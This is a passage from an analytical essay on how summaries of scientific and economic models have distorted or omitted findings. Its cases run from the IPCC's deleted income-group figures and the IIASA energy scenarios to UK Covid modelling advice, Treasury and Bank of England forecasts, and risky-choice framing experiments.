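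### The figures that governments removed in 2014

The same meeting also removed a much larger part of the draft, which sorted countries into four income groups, using World Bank categories, and showed how each group's emissions had changed. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that emissions had begun to level off in industrialised countries and were rising fast in upper-middle-income ones. Governments were due to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and neither group of countries wanted a chart that implied it should do more.

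A smaller group of delegates argued over the categories for three days. The authors defended income as the most important determinant of emissions of the indicators they had assessed, and warned that other groupings would hide how little the poorest countries emit. Opponents replied that sorting countries by income at one point in time biased the results, that income did not "capture history", and that negotiators would use the groups against them. David Victor, one of the report's lead authors, said in an interview for *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) that the opponents included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section except in a footnote, but that failed too.

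Delegates then deleted the income-group figures, a figure of emissions by region and the related text from the SPM, along with two references to chapters of the full report that discussed the income groups. The material stayed in the full report. The SPM's section on international cooperation also shrank. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the writing of that section, complained that delegates had cut almost 75% of the text. Mach and colleagues, who compared matching paragraphs with an earlier draft, put the reduction at 66%, from 677 words to 233.

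Three articles in *Science* that July drew different lessons. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust. They argued that removing the country data had also removed useful information, including evidence about how trade affects emissions. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha answered in *Political implications of data presentation* that government approval distinguishes an SPM from the many technical reports, and that shielding scientists from governments would make the SPM less relevant. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier. Victor doubted that this would help, since almost none of the 38,000 comments had contained any hint of the fight over country data.

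Minx and Edenhofer wrote the third article, and their proposal that assessments map alternative pathways came out of this work. Edenhofer had co-chaired the group responsible for the report. In the statement PIK published, he denied that the SPM had become a summary by policymakers, arguing that what remained still rested on the science.

Edenhofer was right that the remaining text was sound, but Victor was complaining about what was missing. The omission suited negotiators who did not want attention on fast-growing emissions. Their resistance shows that they expected the figures to matter in the talks, but it does not show that removing them changed what any government agreed to in Paris. Outsiders can use the drafts, the Technical Summary and the meeting record to see what was left out, whereas an official who asks an LLM for a one-page summary gets no such record.

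### A lean towards the severe end

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, measured the direction of the changes across all six IPCC assessments. They matched claims in the Technical Summaries with claims in the Summaries for Policymakers (SPMs), and claims in the SPMs with coverage in ten major US and UK news outlets. LLMs scored each of the roughly 114,000 pairs. At both steps, the later text tended towards the more severe end of its source but stayed within the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges.

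Most of the lean came from stressing the larger magnitudes within a range. For example, the sixth assessment gives a range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100, across all its scenarios. "Up to a metre" is accurate, but leaves out the lower end. Dropping expressions of uncertainty contributed less to the lean, and choosing worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing. (Keeping the IPCC's probability words has its own problems, since *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* reports that readers see less scientific consensus behind terms like "unlikely" than behind equivalent positive ones.)

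Pielke reports modest effect sizes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* (He also proposed the honest-broker standard and has long criticised the IPCC's use of scenarios.) The LLMs scored the shift in severity from −2 to +2. The average shift between the Technical Summary and the SPM was between 4% and 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and peaked in 2007. News coverage added another 5% to 9%. Since the maximum is 2, a 13% shift is an average score of 0.26, which would result if 26 of every 100 claims moved up one step and the rest did not move. A 4% shift needs only 8 such claims. Most sentences in an SPM could therefore be faithful to their source even though the document as a whole shifts towards greater severity. The average also treats every step on the scale as the same size, which may not be true.

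Three LLMs from different developers scored the pairs: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three found a shift in the same direction, although Gemini's scores were lower. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one LLM, but they could share a bias because they were trained on much of the same text. They might rate any short sentence without a range as more alarming than the longer sentence it came from. Researchers could check for this by having human coders score a sample of the pairs, or by swapping source and summary, which should reverse the sign of the score. A shared bias would matter less when comparing an LLM's summary with an SPM, because it would inflate both scores, unless the scoring LLMs treat text by other LLMs differently from text by people.

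It is also unclear who caused the shift in the SPMs, because the comparison between the Technical Summary and the final SPM includes both the authors' drafting and the governments' changes. Scoring the intermediate drafts that Mach and colleagues used would separate the two. The comparison may also miss part of the shift if authors edited the Technical Summary to match the approved SPM, a practice known as trickle-back.

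Pielke says the result refutes Brysse and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama" and understate risks. That goes too far, because Brysse and colleagues compared scientists' projections with what the evidence warranted, whereas Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with a Technical Summary. If the Technical Summary understates a risk, an SPM that leans towards its severe end might be closer to the truth. Governments also sometimes push for milder wording. In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted an SPM to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia's opposition kept the line out.

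The lean in the press is less surprising, since severe outcomes make better news. Left- and right-leaning outlets showed similar patterns, and Pielke reports that the result held when Galiani and colleagues removed the outlets that exaggerated most and least. *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to 'solutions-based reporting'* (Keating, 2025) describes research that found US and UK coverage of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions shifting from negative impacts to solutions. That shift doesn't necessarily contradict the lean, since an article about solutions can still quote the larger number. Campaigners can stray further from a finding than newspapers do. *Communications* (2022) describes how a paragraph from the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming became the headline of a campaign warning that only 12 years remained to prevent dangerous climate change.

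Readers of a slanted text don't necessarily adopt its slant. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports that British parliamentarians underestimate how urgently global emissions must peak, whereas one would expect them to overestimate it if they had absorbed an exaggerated message. The paper also notes that little is known about whether parliamentarians understand the main messages of IPCC summaries.

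### Energy models that returned their inputs

A summary can match the technical report and still mislead readers about what the models contributed. In the 1970s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) spent seven years and about $6.5 million studying the world's energy system. It used computer models to produce a high and a low scenario up to 2030. It published the results in 1981 as *Energy in a Finite World*, with an 850-page technical volume, a 225-page volume for general readers and a 60-page executive summary, half of it about the scenarios. IIASA said that the scenarios were not predictions, but it drew "robust conclusions" from them.

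Bill Keepin came to IIASA that year to study the models and ended up investigating them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin 1983), he bypassed the models and calculated the future energy supply directly from the input assumptions. His results were nearly identical to the published scenarios.

Keepin also found that small changes to uncertain inputs greatly altered the scenarios. The supply model chose the cheapest mix of energy sources within set limits, so a source slightly cheaper than its rivals would take as much of the market as the limits allowed. Fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, had a large role in the scenarios, which Keepin traced to a 2% cost advantage that the inputs introduced 25 years into the future. One of the "robust" conclusions implied building a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years. IIASA's early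 tests had revealed the sensitivity, but the final reports did not cite them.

Keepin published the criticism in 1984 in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, and Brian Wynne made a related case in the journal *Policy Sciences*. Häfele, who had led the study, replied with Rogner in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argued that Keepin had misunderstood the models' purpose, which was to keep a huge set of assumptions about seven world regions consistent, not to forecast. For instance, the models kept coal imports within what other regions could export. Häfele and Rogner said the inputs came from years of earlier research, and that a critic could easily reproduce the answer once that work was done.

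Häfele and Rogner also reran one of Keepin's tests for North America, in which a 16% rise in nuclear costs and 7% more coal had eliminated nuclear power by 2030. The 7% was the increase in total coal over the whole period, but the limit on coal mining in 2030 had risen by almost 40%. When they raised that limit by only 7%, nuclear power survived. The correction was fair, but their own result hardly looks robust, since nuclear output in 2030 still fell by two thirds and output from breeder reactors by almost nine tenths.

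In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993), Schrattenholzer, a member of the original modelling team, checked the scenarios against events. The low scenario came close to actual world energy use up to 1990. Its biggest miss was nuclear power, the part that Keepin had found to depend on a small assumed difference in cost. Its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the median of projections collected by 1992.

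Häfele and Rogner maintained that the models only kept the assumptions consistent. If so, the executive summary should have presented the growth of nuclear power as the team's judgement. Neither a person nor an LLM condensing the 850-page report could have discovered this problem by checking the summary against the full text, because that required sensitivity tests that IIASA left out.

### A high-emissions scenario presented as the expected future

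Much of the research behind the last two IPCC assessments used a very-high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor SSP5-8.5. Extreme scenarios are useful to climate modellers because the climate's response to them stands out from its internal variability. But many people who used the results presented this scenario as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect without new climate policies.

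Pielke considers the scenario implausible and argues that it gained this status without anyone intending to mislead. Its developers supplied a high-end case, and researchers ran it because it was available and often suited their questions. IPCC authors then assessed the resulting papers, and journalists picked the most dramatic results. Pielke also faults the IPCC for showing ranges across scenarios, such as 1.4 to 4.4°C of warming, that readers will naturally mistake for a probability distribution.

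Defenders of climate science concede part of this. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* cites the climate news site Carbon Brief, which notes that the scenario's creators never meant it as the most likely outcome. They attached "no likelihood or preference" to any scenario. Carbon Brief blames a breakdown in communication between energy modellers and climate modellers. When a revision of the scenarios revived the argument in May 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather replied that today's scenarios differ from those of 15 years ago "because the world is different today".

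In the reply, Hausfather explains why a scenario that once seemed possible may now look implausible, but does not defend the label "business as usual", which Carbon Brief and Pielke both reject. Pielke also says the scenario helped establish climate change as an "existential risk" in policy, but does not trace any particular decision to the scenario.

The dispute also affects how to interpret Galiani and colleagues' finding that the choice of scenario explains almost none of the lean. The sea level rise range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres runs from the low end of the lowest scenario to the high end of the highest. A writer who says "up to a metre" has therefore used the high-emissions scenario without naming it, and Pielke points out that the scoring can count this as emphasising a large magnitude. Giving a separate range for each scenario would avoid the ambiguity.

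## What happened when people summarised epidemic and economic models

Governments take a week to approve an IPCC summary that took months to draft. British scientists summarising epidemic models in 2020 often had a few days, and ministers acted on their summaries almost at once. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, gives the fullest account of how that advice reached ministers, using documents and testimony from the public inquiry she chaired.

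### From the modelling groups to the prime minister

Research groups at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and other universities brought their results to SPI-M-O, the pandemic modelling group, which compared and challenged them. SAGE, the wider scientific committee, combined SPI-M-O's conclusions with evidence from other disciplines. Its secretariat wrote minutes, and the two chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, approved them. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person.

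SAGE's minutes gave a single consensus view, as a review of the 2009 swine flu response had recommended. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, objected that leaving out minority views gave ministers too few options and so steered their decisions. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's view. Hallett concludes that consensus worked on balance. But the minutes only occasionally recorded how confident SAGE was, and Whitty later said they should have done so from the start.

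Very few people could check the final summary. Whitty said he and Vallance conveyed the spread of opinion when they spoke to ministers, but that helped only the people in the room. Officials who had observed SAGE could have challenged the minutes, although Hallett is unsure that they felt able to. The scientists rarely learned how anyone had used their work, and one said it seemed to vanish into "a black hole". In Northern Ireland, two advisers condensed SAGE's output for ministers. The deputy first minister, Michelle O'Neill, told the inquiry she still did not know whether she had heard the advisers' reading of SAGE or the views of their UK counterparts. Hallett found no evidence that politicians there had asked for the papers.

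### Report 9

On 2 March 2020 the modelling committee wrote that up to four-fifths of Britons could catch the virus and that one in a hundred might die. In a population of nearly 70 million, that means more than 500,000 deaths. The committee did not state that total, as Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus* points out. An Imperial table of the same date, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (2020), gave the effects of each measure as percentage reductions. Percentages help in comparing policies, but they do not show how many people would still die. Johnson may also have found them hard to follow. Vallance wrote in his diary that June that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

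Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published the totals two weeks later in *Report 9*. They simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result for Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | Nobody changes their behaviour | About 510,000 deaths; peak demand for critical care over 30 times supply |
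| Best mitigation | Sick people isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s keep their distance, for three to four months | Half the deaths; peak demand still eight times surge capacity |
| Suppression | Everyone keeps their distance, sick people isolate and households quarantine, perhaps with schools closed, until there is a vaccine | Cases fall to low levels but rebound if measures stop |

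The figure of 510,000 deaths described an unlikely scenario and was not a forecast. Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario unlikely themselves, because people would probably change their behaviour without any government order. The sentence that gives the total has no range, although their estimate of the fatality rate ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. With the same number of infections, those rates would imply about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Their comparison of policies was more robust, because varying the fatality rate between 0.25% and 1% made little difference to how well each policy did relative to the others.

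The summary at the front of Report 9 says that even the best mitigation would probably leave "hundreds of thousands of deaths", but it gives neither the figure of 510,000 deaths nor half that number. Journalists wanted a number, and AOL's *Covid-19* (2020) reported that 250,000 people could die if the government tried only to slow the virus. BuzzFeed also linked the figure to that scenario. These were fair summaries. Imperial College London's press release quoted Neil Ferguson, the team's leader, on the same scenario, but he began by saying that mitigation might halve deaths.

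The version of *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* that SAGE considered on 16 March differed slightly from the public one. Its summary says that the best form of suppression would, at least initially, require closing schools and universities. The public summary says that closures "may" be needed and warns that they could keep health workers at home. An official who read only the SAGE summary would have thought the case for closing schools was stronger than someone who read the public one. The public version also says that it leaves out both ethical and economic implications, while the SAGE version mentions only the ethical ones. Yet both summaries call suppression "the preferred policy option", even though nobody can reach that judgement by considering only infections and hospital beds.

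Ministers relied on more than Report 9. According to the government's page for the paper, it was one of four that informed SPI-M-O's consensus view, and SAGE also had a slide pack of extracts, *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID19) intervention strategies* (2020). Steven Riley, another Imperial professor, had already urged an end to mitigation in a paper dated 9 March. Channel 4 News later revealed that paper in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). Outsiders could examine Report 9 as soon as it appeared. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*, Ian Hall of the University of Nottingham pointed out that nobody knew the true infection rate, so the modellers had to make assumptions about severity.

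### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second lockdown for England at a televised press conference, where Vallance showed a chart of possible winter deaths. It plotted scenarios from four modelling groups, all assuming no new restrictions. The highest peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the spring peak.

The modellers had drawn up these scenarios about three weeks earlier as drafts for worst-case planning. By the time the public saw the chart, the group responsible for the highest line had produced lower estimates. The highest line also implied around 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual number was between 200 and 300. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, responded on 5 November by warning that using figures without publishing their sources and assumptions could confuse people and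 undermine confidence. It asked governments to publish both whenever they cited models.

A reasonable worst-case scenario describes the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Hospital managers need such scenarios to plan beds. The scenarios are a poor guide to what will happen, but Hallett found that the government used them in its public case for the lockdown. When deaths stayed far below 4,000 a day, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for making a bad prediction.

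*Chapter 5* blames news outlets for the focus on the highest line, but the government itself had shown the chart on television. The government could have made a better argument using SPI-M-O's short-term projections, which extended current trends by a few weeks and depended on far fewer assumptions about the winter. These showed that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed spring levels unless policy or behaviour changed.

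### The inquiry's own summary

The inquiry made a similar mistake when it condensed its 800-page report into an executive summary. The summary said "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the real one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The main report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, a statement on publication day, Hallett said instead that "the evidence suggests" deaths would have fallen by 48%.

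Humpherson (2026), the head of the statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result. He also found that the summary attributed the 23,000 to an earlier mandatory lockdown, when the scenario had changed more than that. Ferguson, whose evidence supplied the 48%, confirmed to the regulator that the voluntary measures of 16 March had also been brought forward by a week, so the figure measured the effect of both changes.

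In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that the word "established" was "too definitive" and said the inquiry had tightened its checks on later summaries. He maintained that the wording did not affect the wider finding, which rested on all the evidence. He conceded less about the scenario, noting that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the assumption clear, which Humpherson had also acknowledged. A reader could have found the false certainty by comparing the summary with the main report, but could have discovered the change to the scenario only by asking the modeller.

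Some critics went further, complaining that the inquiry faulted ministers for mistaking scenarios for forecasts and then presented a scenario as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. That is a fair criticism of the summary. They also complained, wrongly, that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal; *Science Translational Medicine* had published it.

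The inquiry could establish what a document left out, but not how ministers would have acted in March 2020 with a better summary. Even the 23,000 figure, the estimated effect of acting a week earlier, came from a model. Hallett and her witnesses also knew how the epidemic had turned out, and many witnesses had their own decisions to defend.

### Modellers who did not know the aims

Some of what was missing from the advice had never been modelled. openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* reports that Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". An epidemic's course depends on what the government will do, so every scenario has to assume something about policy, and leaving policy out means assuming the government will do nothing. In 2020 ministers did not tell the modellers what they were planning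 or what they would count as a good, or less bad, outcome, so the modellers had to guess.

Their guesses affected which options they studied. John Edmunds, another member of the group, said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdown in detail in early March because he could not tell whether such measures were politically acceptable. After Cabinet Office staff began attending meetings in January 2021, the modellers gathered that success meant avoiding another major surge over the next six months. They could then give usable advice, which was to lift restrictions slowly and leave enough time between steps to measure the effect of each.

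There is also a case for keeping policy aims away from the scientists. GO-Science told the inquiry that SAGE's role was to advise, and that elected politicians had to balance the competing considerations. Modellers who know which result a minister hopes for may lean towards it when they choose assumptions, and the public may suspect them of doing so even if they don't. Vallance and Whitty never reported the government's private discussions to SAGE, which Hallett says helped keep SAGE's advice free from outside influence. Scientists can also be suspected of setting policy. According to The Independent, Ferguson had to deny at the inquiry that he had stepped "over the line" by telling ministers to lock down.

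These positions are more compatible than they seem. A minister can tell modellers which outcomes matter without asking for a particular answer, and Hallett recommends both clearer objectives and a protected space for advice. She also wants governments to share their "red lines", but Edmunds's evidence suggests some caution. If ministers had declared lockdown unacceptable in early March, SPI-M-O would probably have modelled it even later. Modellers should know what ministers want to achieve, but also model some options that ministers have ruled out.

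In public, ministers described the relationship differently, saying some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, saying that scientists offered advice and politicians then decided. Whitty thought it could mislead, because ministers also, and rightly, weighed economic, social and operational concerns. Hallett agrees with Whitty. The phrase hid the ministers' own judgement and implied that scientists held one settled view, when SAGE's minutes had merged several views. In its March 2026 reply, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy transparently and methodically.

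### The missing economic models

Ministers who wanted to weigh deaths against jobs had little evidence about the economic side. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023) that the Treasury never estimated the total cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. That would have required knowing how the virus and the economy would have developed without restrictions, which was hard to know because people had started to change their behaviour before restrictions began. The Treasury did model narrower effects, such as how closing schools would affect parents' work.

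Her argument is a good reason to distrust a single total, but a weaker reason not to produce scenarios, since the epidemiologists ran scenarios despite the same uncertainty about behaviour. Hallett notes that the Treasury did not use SAGE's behavioural scientists. Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise.

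The briefings the Treasury did write could be one-sided. In September 2020, when ministers were considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to slow the second wave, a briefing for the chancellor said that further measures were "likely to be catastrophic" for the economy and listed the industries that would suffer. It did not discuss the economic damage from letting infections rise. Lombardelli replied that nobody at the hearing knew what had been asked for, and that other papers would have covered the effects of the virus. The briefing also advised the chancellor to "push back strongly", which suggests that it was meant to help him argue one side. That would have mattered less if ministers had also had a balanced analysis, but Hallett found little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached them in any of the four nations. As late as October, Johnson wrote, "Please can I see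 some SERIOUS economic analysis".

Robert Harrison, an official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that different departments interpreted the evidence differently, and that ministers had to work out under great pressure whose analysis was right. He was used to a system that gave ministers "our best people's best guess" as a common starting point. SAGE was criticised for offering only one view, but on the economy ministers had no agreed view.

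### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has much more practice at presenting uncertainty. From 1996 it published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, which shows past inflation as a line and the future as shaded bands that widen with time. In later versions, the Bank's interest-rate committee expected inflation to fall in the darkest, central band 30 times out of 100, in the next pair of bands another 30 times, and in the palest pair 30 more. It expected inflation to fall outside the fan the remaining 10 times. The committee based the fan's width on past forecast errors and adjusted it by judgement. It could also tilt the fan if it thought high inflation was a bigger risk than low inflation.

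A fan chart shows how uncertain the committee is, but not why. A reader can't tell whether the upper edge represents an oil shock or a wage spiral, or how the Bank would respond to either. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, well above the range shown in the fan charts a year earlier. After large forecast errors, which other central banks also made, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

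In his April 2024 report, Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and the public paid them little attention. He wanted the Bank to put less weight on its central forecast and publish selected scenarios beside it. A scenario might assume that energy prices stay high, then show what happens to inflation and how interest rates might have to change, which gives readers the reasons that a fan chart leaves out.

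The Bank has moved in that direction in stages. Lombardelli, who became a deputy governor in July 2024, took charge of implementing the review. In August 2024 the Bank's committee organised its discussion around three cases for how persistent inflation would be. Its May 2025 report set out two scenarios, one with weaker demand and lower inflation, the other with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 the Bank has also published each committee member's short explanation of their vote.

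Scenarios usually come without probabilities, and the pandemic showed that a reader who sees two may treat them as equally likely or take the worse one as a forecast. The Bank's scenarios are less likely to be misread this way than SAGE's were, because the Bank still gives a central forecast for comparison and many of its readers are professional economists. But a minister or journalist reading a one-page summary of the Bank's report may see only one of the scenarios.

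### The £4,300 household

In April 2016, two months before the referendum on leaving the European Union, the Treasury published estimates of how leaving would affect the economy by 2030. It modelled three trading arrangements. Under the middle one, a negotiated trade agreement, it estimated that national income would be 6.2% lower than if Britain stayed, with a range of 4.6% to 7.8%. Dividing the central estimate of lost income by the number of households gave £4,300 a year per household, and the chancellor, George Osborne, centred his argument on that number.

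The range for that arrangement alone is roughly £3,200 to £5,400. Across all three arrangements, it is about £2,400 to £6,600. In the Treasury's favour, £4,300 was the central estimate for the middle case, and the document gave the ranges. Campaigners for leaving rejected the forecast and pointed out that a smaller gain by 2030 was not a fall from current living standards. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had members on both sides of the referendum, made the narrower criticism that many voters would read national income per household as what a family has to spend, although it includes company profits and government revenue.

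The committee's point is more serious than the missing range, because even with the range included, voters would have thought they were reading about their own income.

### Who chose the numbers and who could check them

| Figure | Who chose the scenario | Who made it the headline | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 deaths, March 2020 | Imperial's modellers | Modellers and journalists | Outside scientists, from the published report |
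| 4,000 deaths a day, October 2020 | Modelling groups, for worst-case planning | The government, then the press | Few people until the details came out afterwards |
| £4,300 per household, 2016 | The Treasury | The chancellor | Anyone who read the Treasury's document |
| The Bank's inflation forecast | The interest-rate committee | The committee, then the press | Anyone, against later inflation figures |

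In the economic cases, one institution controlled both the scenario and the summary. This made it easier to hold someone responsible for the headline, but it also let the Treasury choose the arrangement and the unit that suited the chancellor's argument. In the epidemic cases, the work passed between groups, and the modellers who built the scenario behind the 4,000-a-day slide took the blame even though other people had chosen the slide.

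Readers can check only some of these figures against later data. The Bank publishes a forecast, and within months everyone can see how far off it was. Nobody can observe the epidemic Britain would have had if it had done nothing in March 2020, or the economy it would have in 2030 if it had stayed in the European Union. Readers have to examine the assumptions behind those figures instead, and for that they need the underlying papers. SAGE's first papers appeared on 20 March 2020 and its minutes on 29 May. The government did not publish the economic advice that ministers weighed against SAGE's, so outsiders could check only the scientific advice.

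## Experiments on how presentation changes decisions

In an experiment, researchers can give randomly assigned groups the same facts in different words and compare their choices, which a public inquiry cannot do. In most such experiments the researchers wrote the texts themselves, and tests of AI-written text are newer.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes and were told to assume that the scientific estimates of their effects were exact.

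| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 probability that 600 will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will: 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people at risk live, 400 die. Both options leave 200 survivors on average, so a student could reasonably prefer either the certainty or the gamble. A student who prefers certainty should do so in both versions, but the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the text mentioned deaths.

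Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them a little less than the one before. Readers who see the word "saved" tend to start from everyone dying. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. When the options are described by how many people will "die", readers tend to start from everyone living, and 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive.

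Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments applies to results that depend on a scenario, as most model results do. Most people thought a certain loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, yet preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. The researchers then presented the second choice in two steps. There was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus was involved, and if it was, one programme would certainly lose 75 lives while the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were still 10% and 8%, but people now chose as if the virus were certainly involved. An official who reads what each policy would do "if the new variant arrives" could make the same mistake.

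### How well the effect has held up

Later estimates of the effect are smaller. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers put the average framing effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framing effect*, covered studies published from 1997 to 2003 and found 0.44 for risky choices. With an effect of that size, roughly 60% of one group and 40% of the other would choose the certain option. In a 2014 project, 36 teams repeated the disease problem and found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size.

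During the Covid-19 pandemic, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 to choose between two ways of loosening restrictions in their own state, in a scenario where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. Responses to the two wordings of the choice differed by only about five points, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Other evidence suggests that framing still affects people when the subject is real and serious. Most of the 11 other estimates of the framing effect from 2020 that Gaines collected were at least as large as the 2014 project's. In the Gaines survey, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid-19, although that group was too small to be sure.

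Gaines's wording may have weakened the effect by saying that the certain option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes the arithmetic easier. A third group read about both the lives saved and the deaths. They chose the certain option slightly more often than either of the other two groups, though one would expect their choices to fall in between. Giving both numbers is fairer to the reader but does not guarantee a neutral result.

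A more basic objection is that the original versions may not be equivalent in ordinary English. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to switch choices between them. Mandel tested this in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). Most participants read the numbers as "at least", and the effect disappeared when the text made clear that they were exact. Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied in 2016 with experiments that used examples and quizzes to teach participants that saving 200 of 600 meant 400 deaths. Participants who understood this still showed a strong framing effect.

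In risky-choice framing problems, the description of the certain option gives only half of its outcome, whereas the description of the gamble gives both possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 variants that included or omitted different parts of these descriptions, using samples of 906 and 521 people. Some combinations enlarged the framing effect and others removed or reversed it, which prospect theory can't explain. But an effect remained when the descriptions matched across the two versions. DeKay found the same in a larger replication, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026).

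So the classic effect comes partly from omission and partly from wording. In the earlier example of epidemic closures, a writer could avoid the omission by stating that full closure would prevent 8,000 of 12,000 deaths and that 4,000 people would still die, but would still have to decide which number to put first.

### Officials and politicians

One might expect ministers and officials to do better than students, since weighing options is their job. The table shows the share of participants who chose the gamble in three studies. The figures for members of parliament (MPs) and citizens are estimates from a statistical model.

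| Group | Text about lives saved | Text about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% |
| World Bank and UK aid staff | 22% | 65% |
| MPs in Belgium, Canada and Israel | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same countries | 36% | 71% |

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the UK's aid ministry. About 2,600 of them answered a version of the disease problem with 12,000 people at risk, around the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The text about lives saved did not state that infected people would otherwise die, so the two versions were not fully equivalent. Responses to them still differed by 43 points, although Banuri and colleagues argue that this flaw should have narrowed the gap.

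The same staff also had trouble interpreting a small table of raw results. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some saw them labelled as a skin cream trial and others as a minimum wage study. The share who drew the right conclusion was 65% with the skin cream labels but only 45%, worse than guessing, with the minimum wage labels. Staff who favoured more equal incomes did better when the numbers supported minimum wages, while those who favoured larger income differences did better when the numbers went against minimum wages. Officials' own views could therefore bias their reading of a model's results even if they received the raw output instead of a summary.

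Politicians are harder to recruit, so most studies of them are smaller. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) concluded that framing strongly affects politicians' choices about risk. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report that the wording moved 154 MPs by 39 points and 1,557 citizens by 35. Changing how accountable the MPs would be for their choice had no clear overall effect.

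The one null result came from Israel, where the estimated share of MPs choosing the gamble rose from 53% to 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 29 Israeli MPs took part, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. Israeli citizens did show a clear effect. Sheffer and Loewen later found that framing also shifted the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States (*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*).

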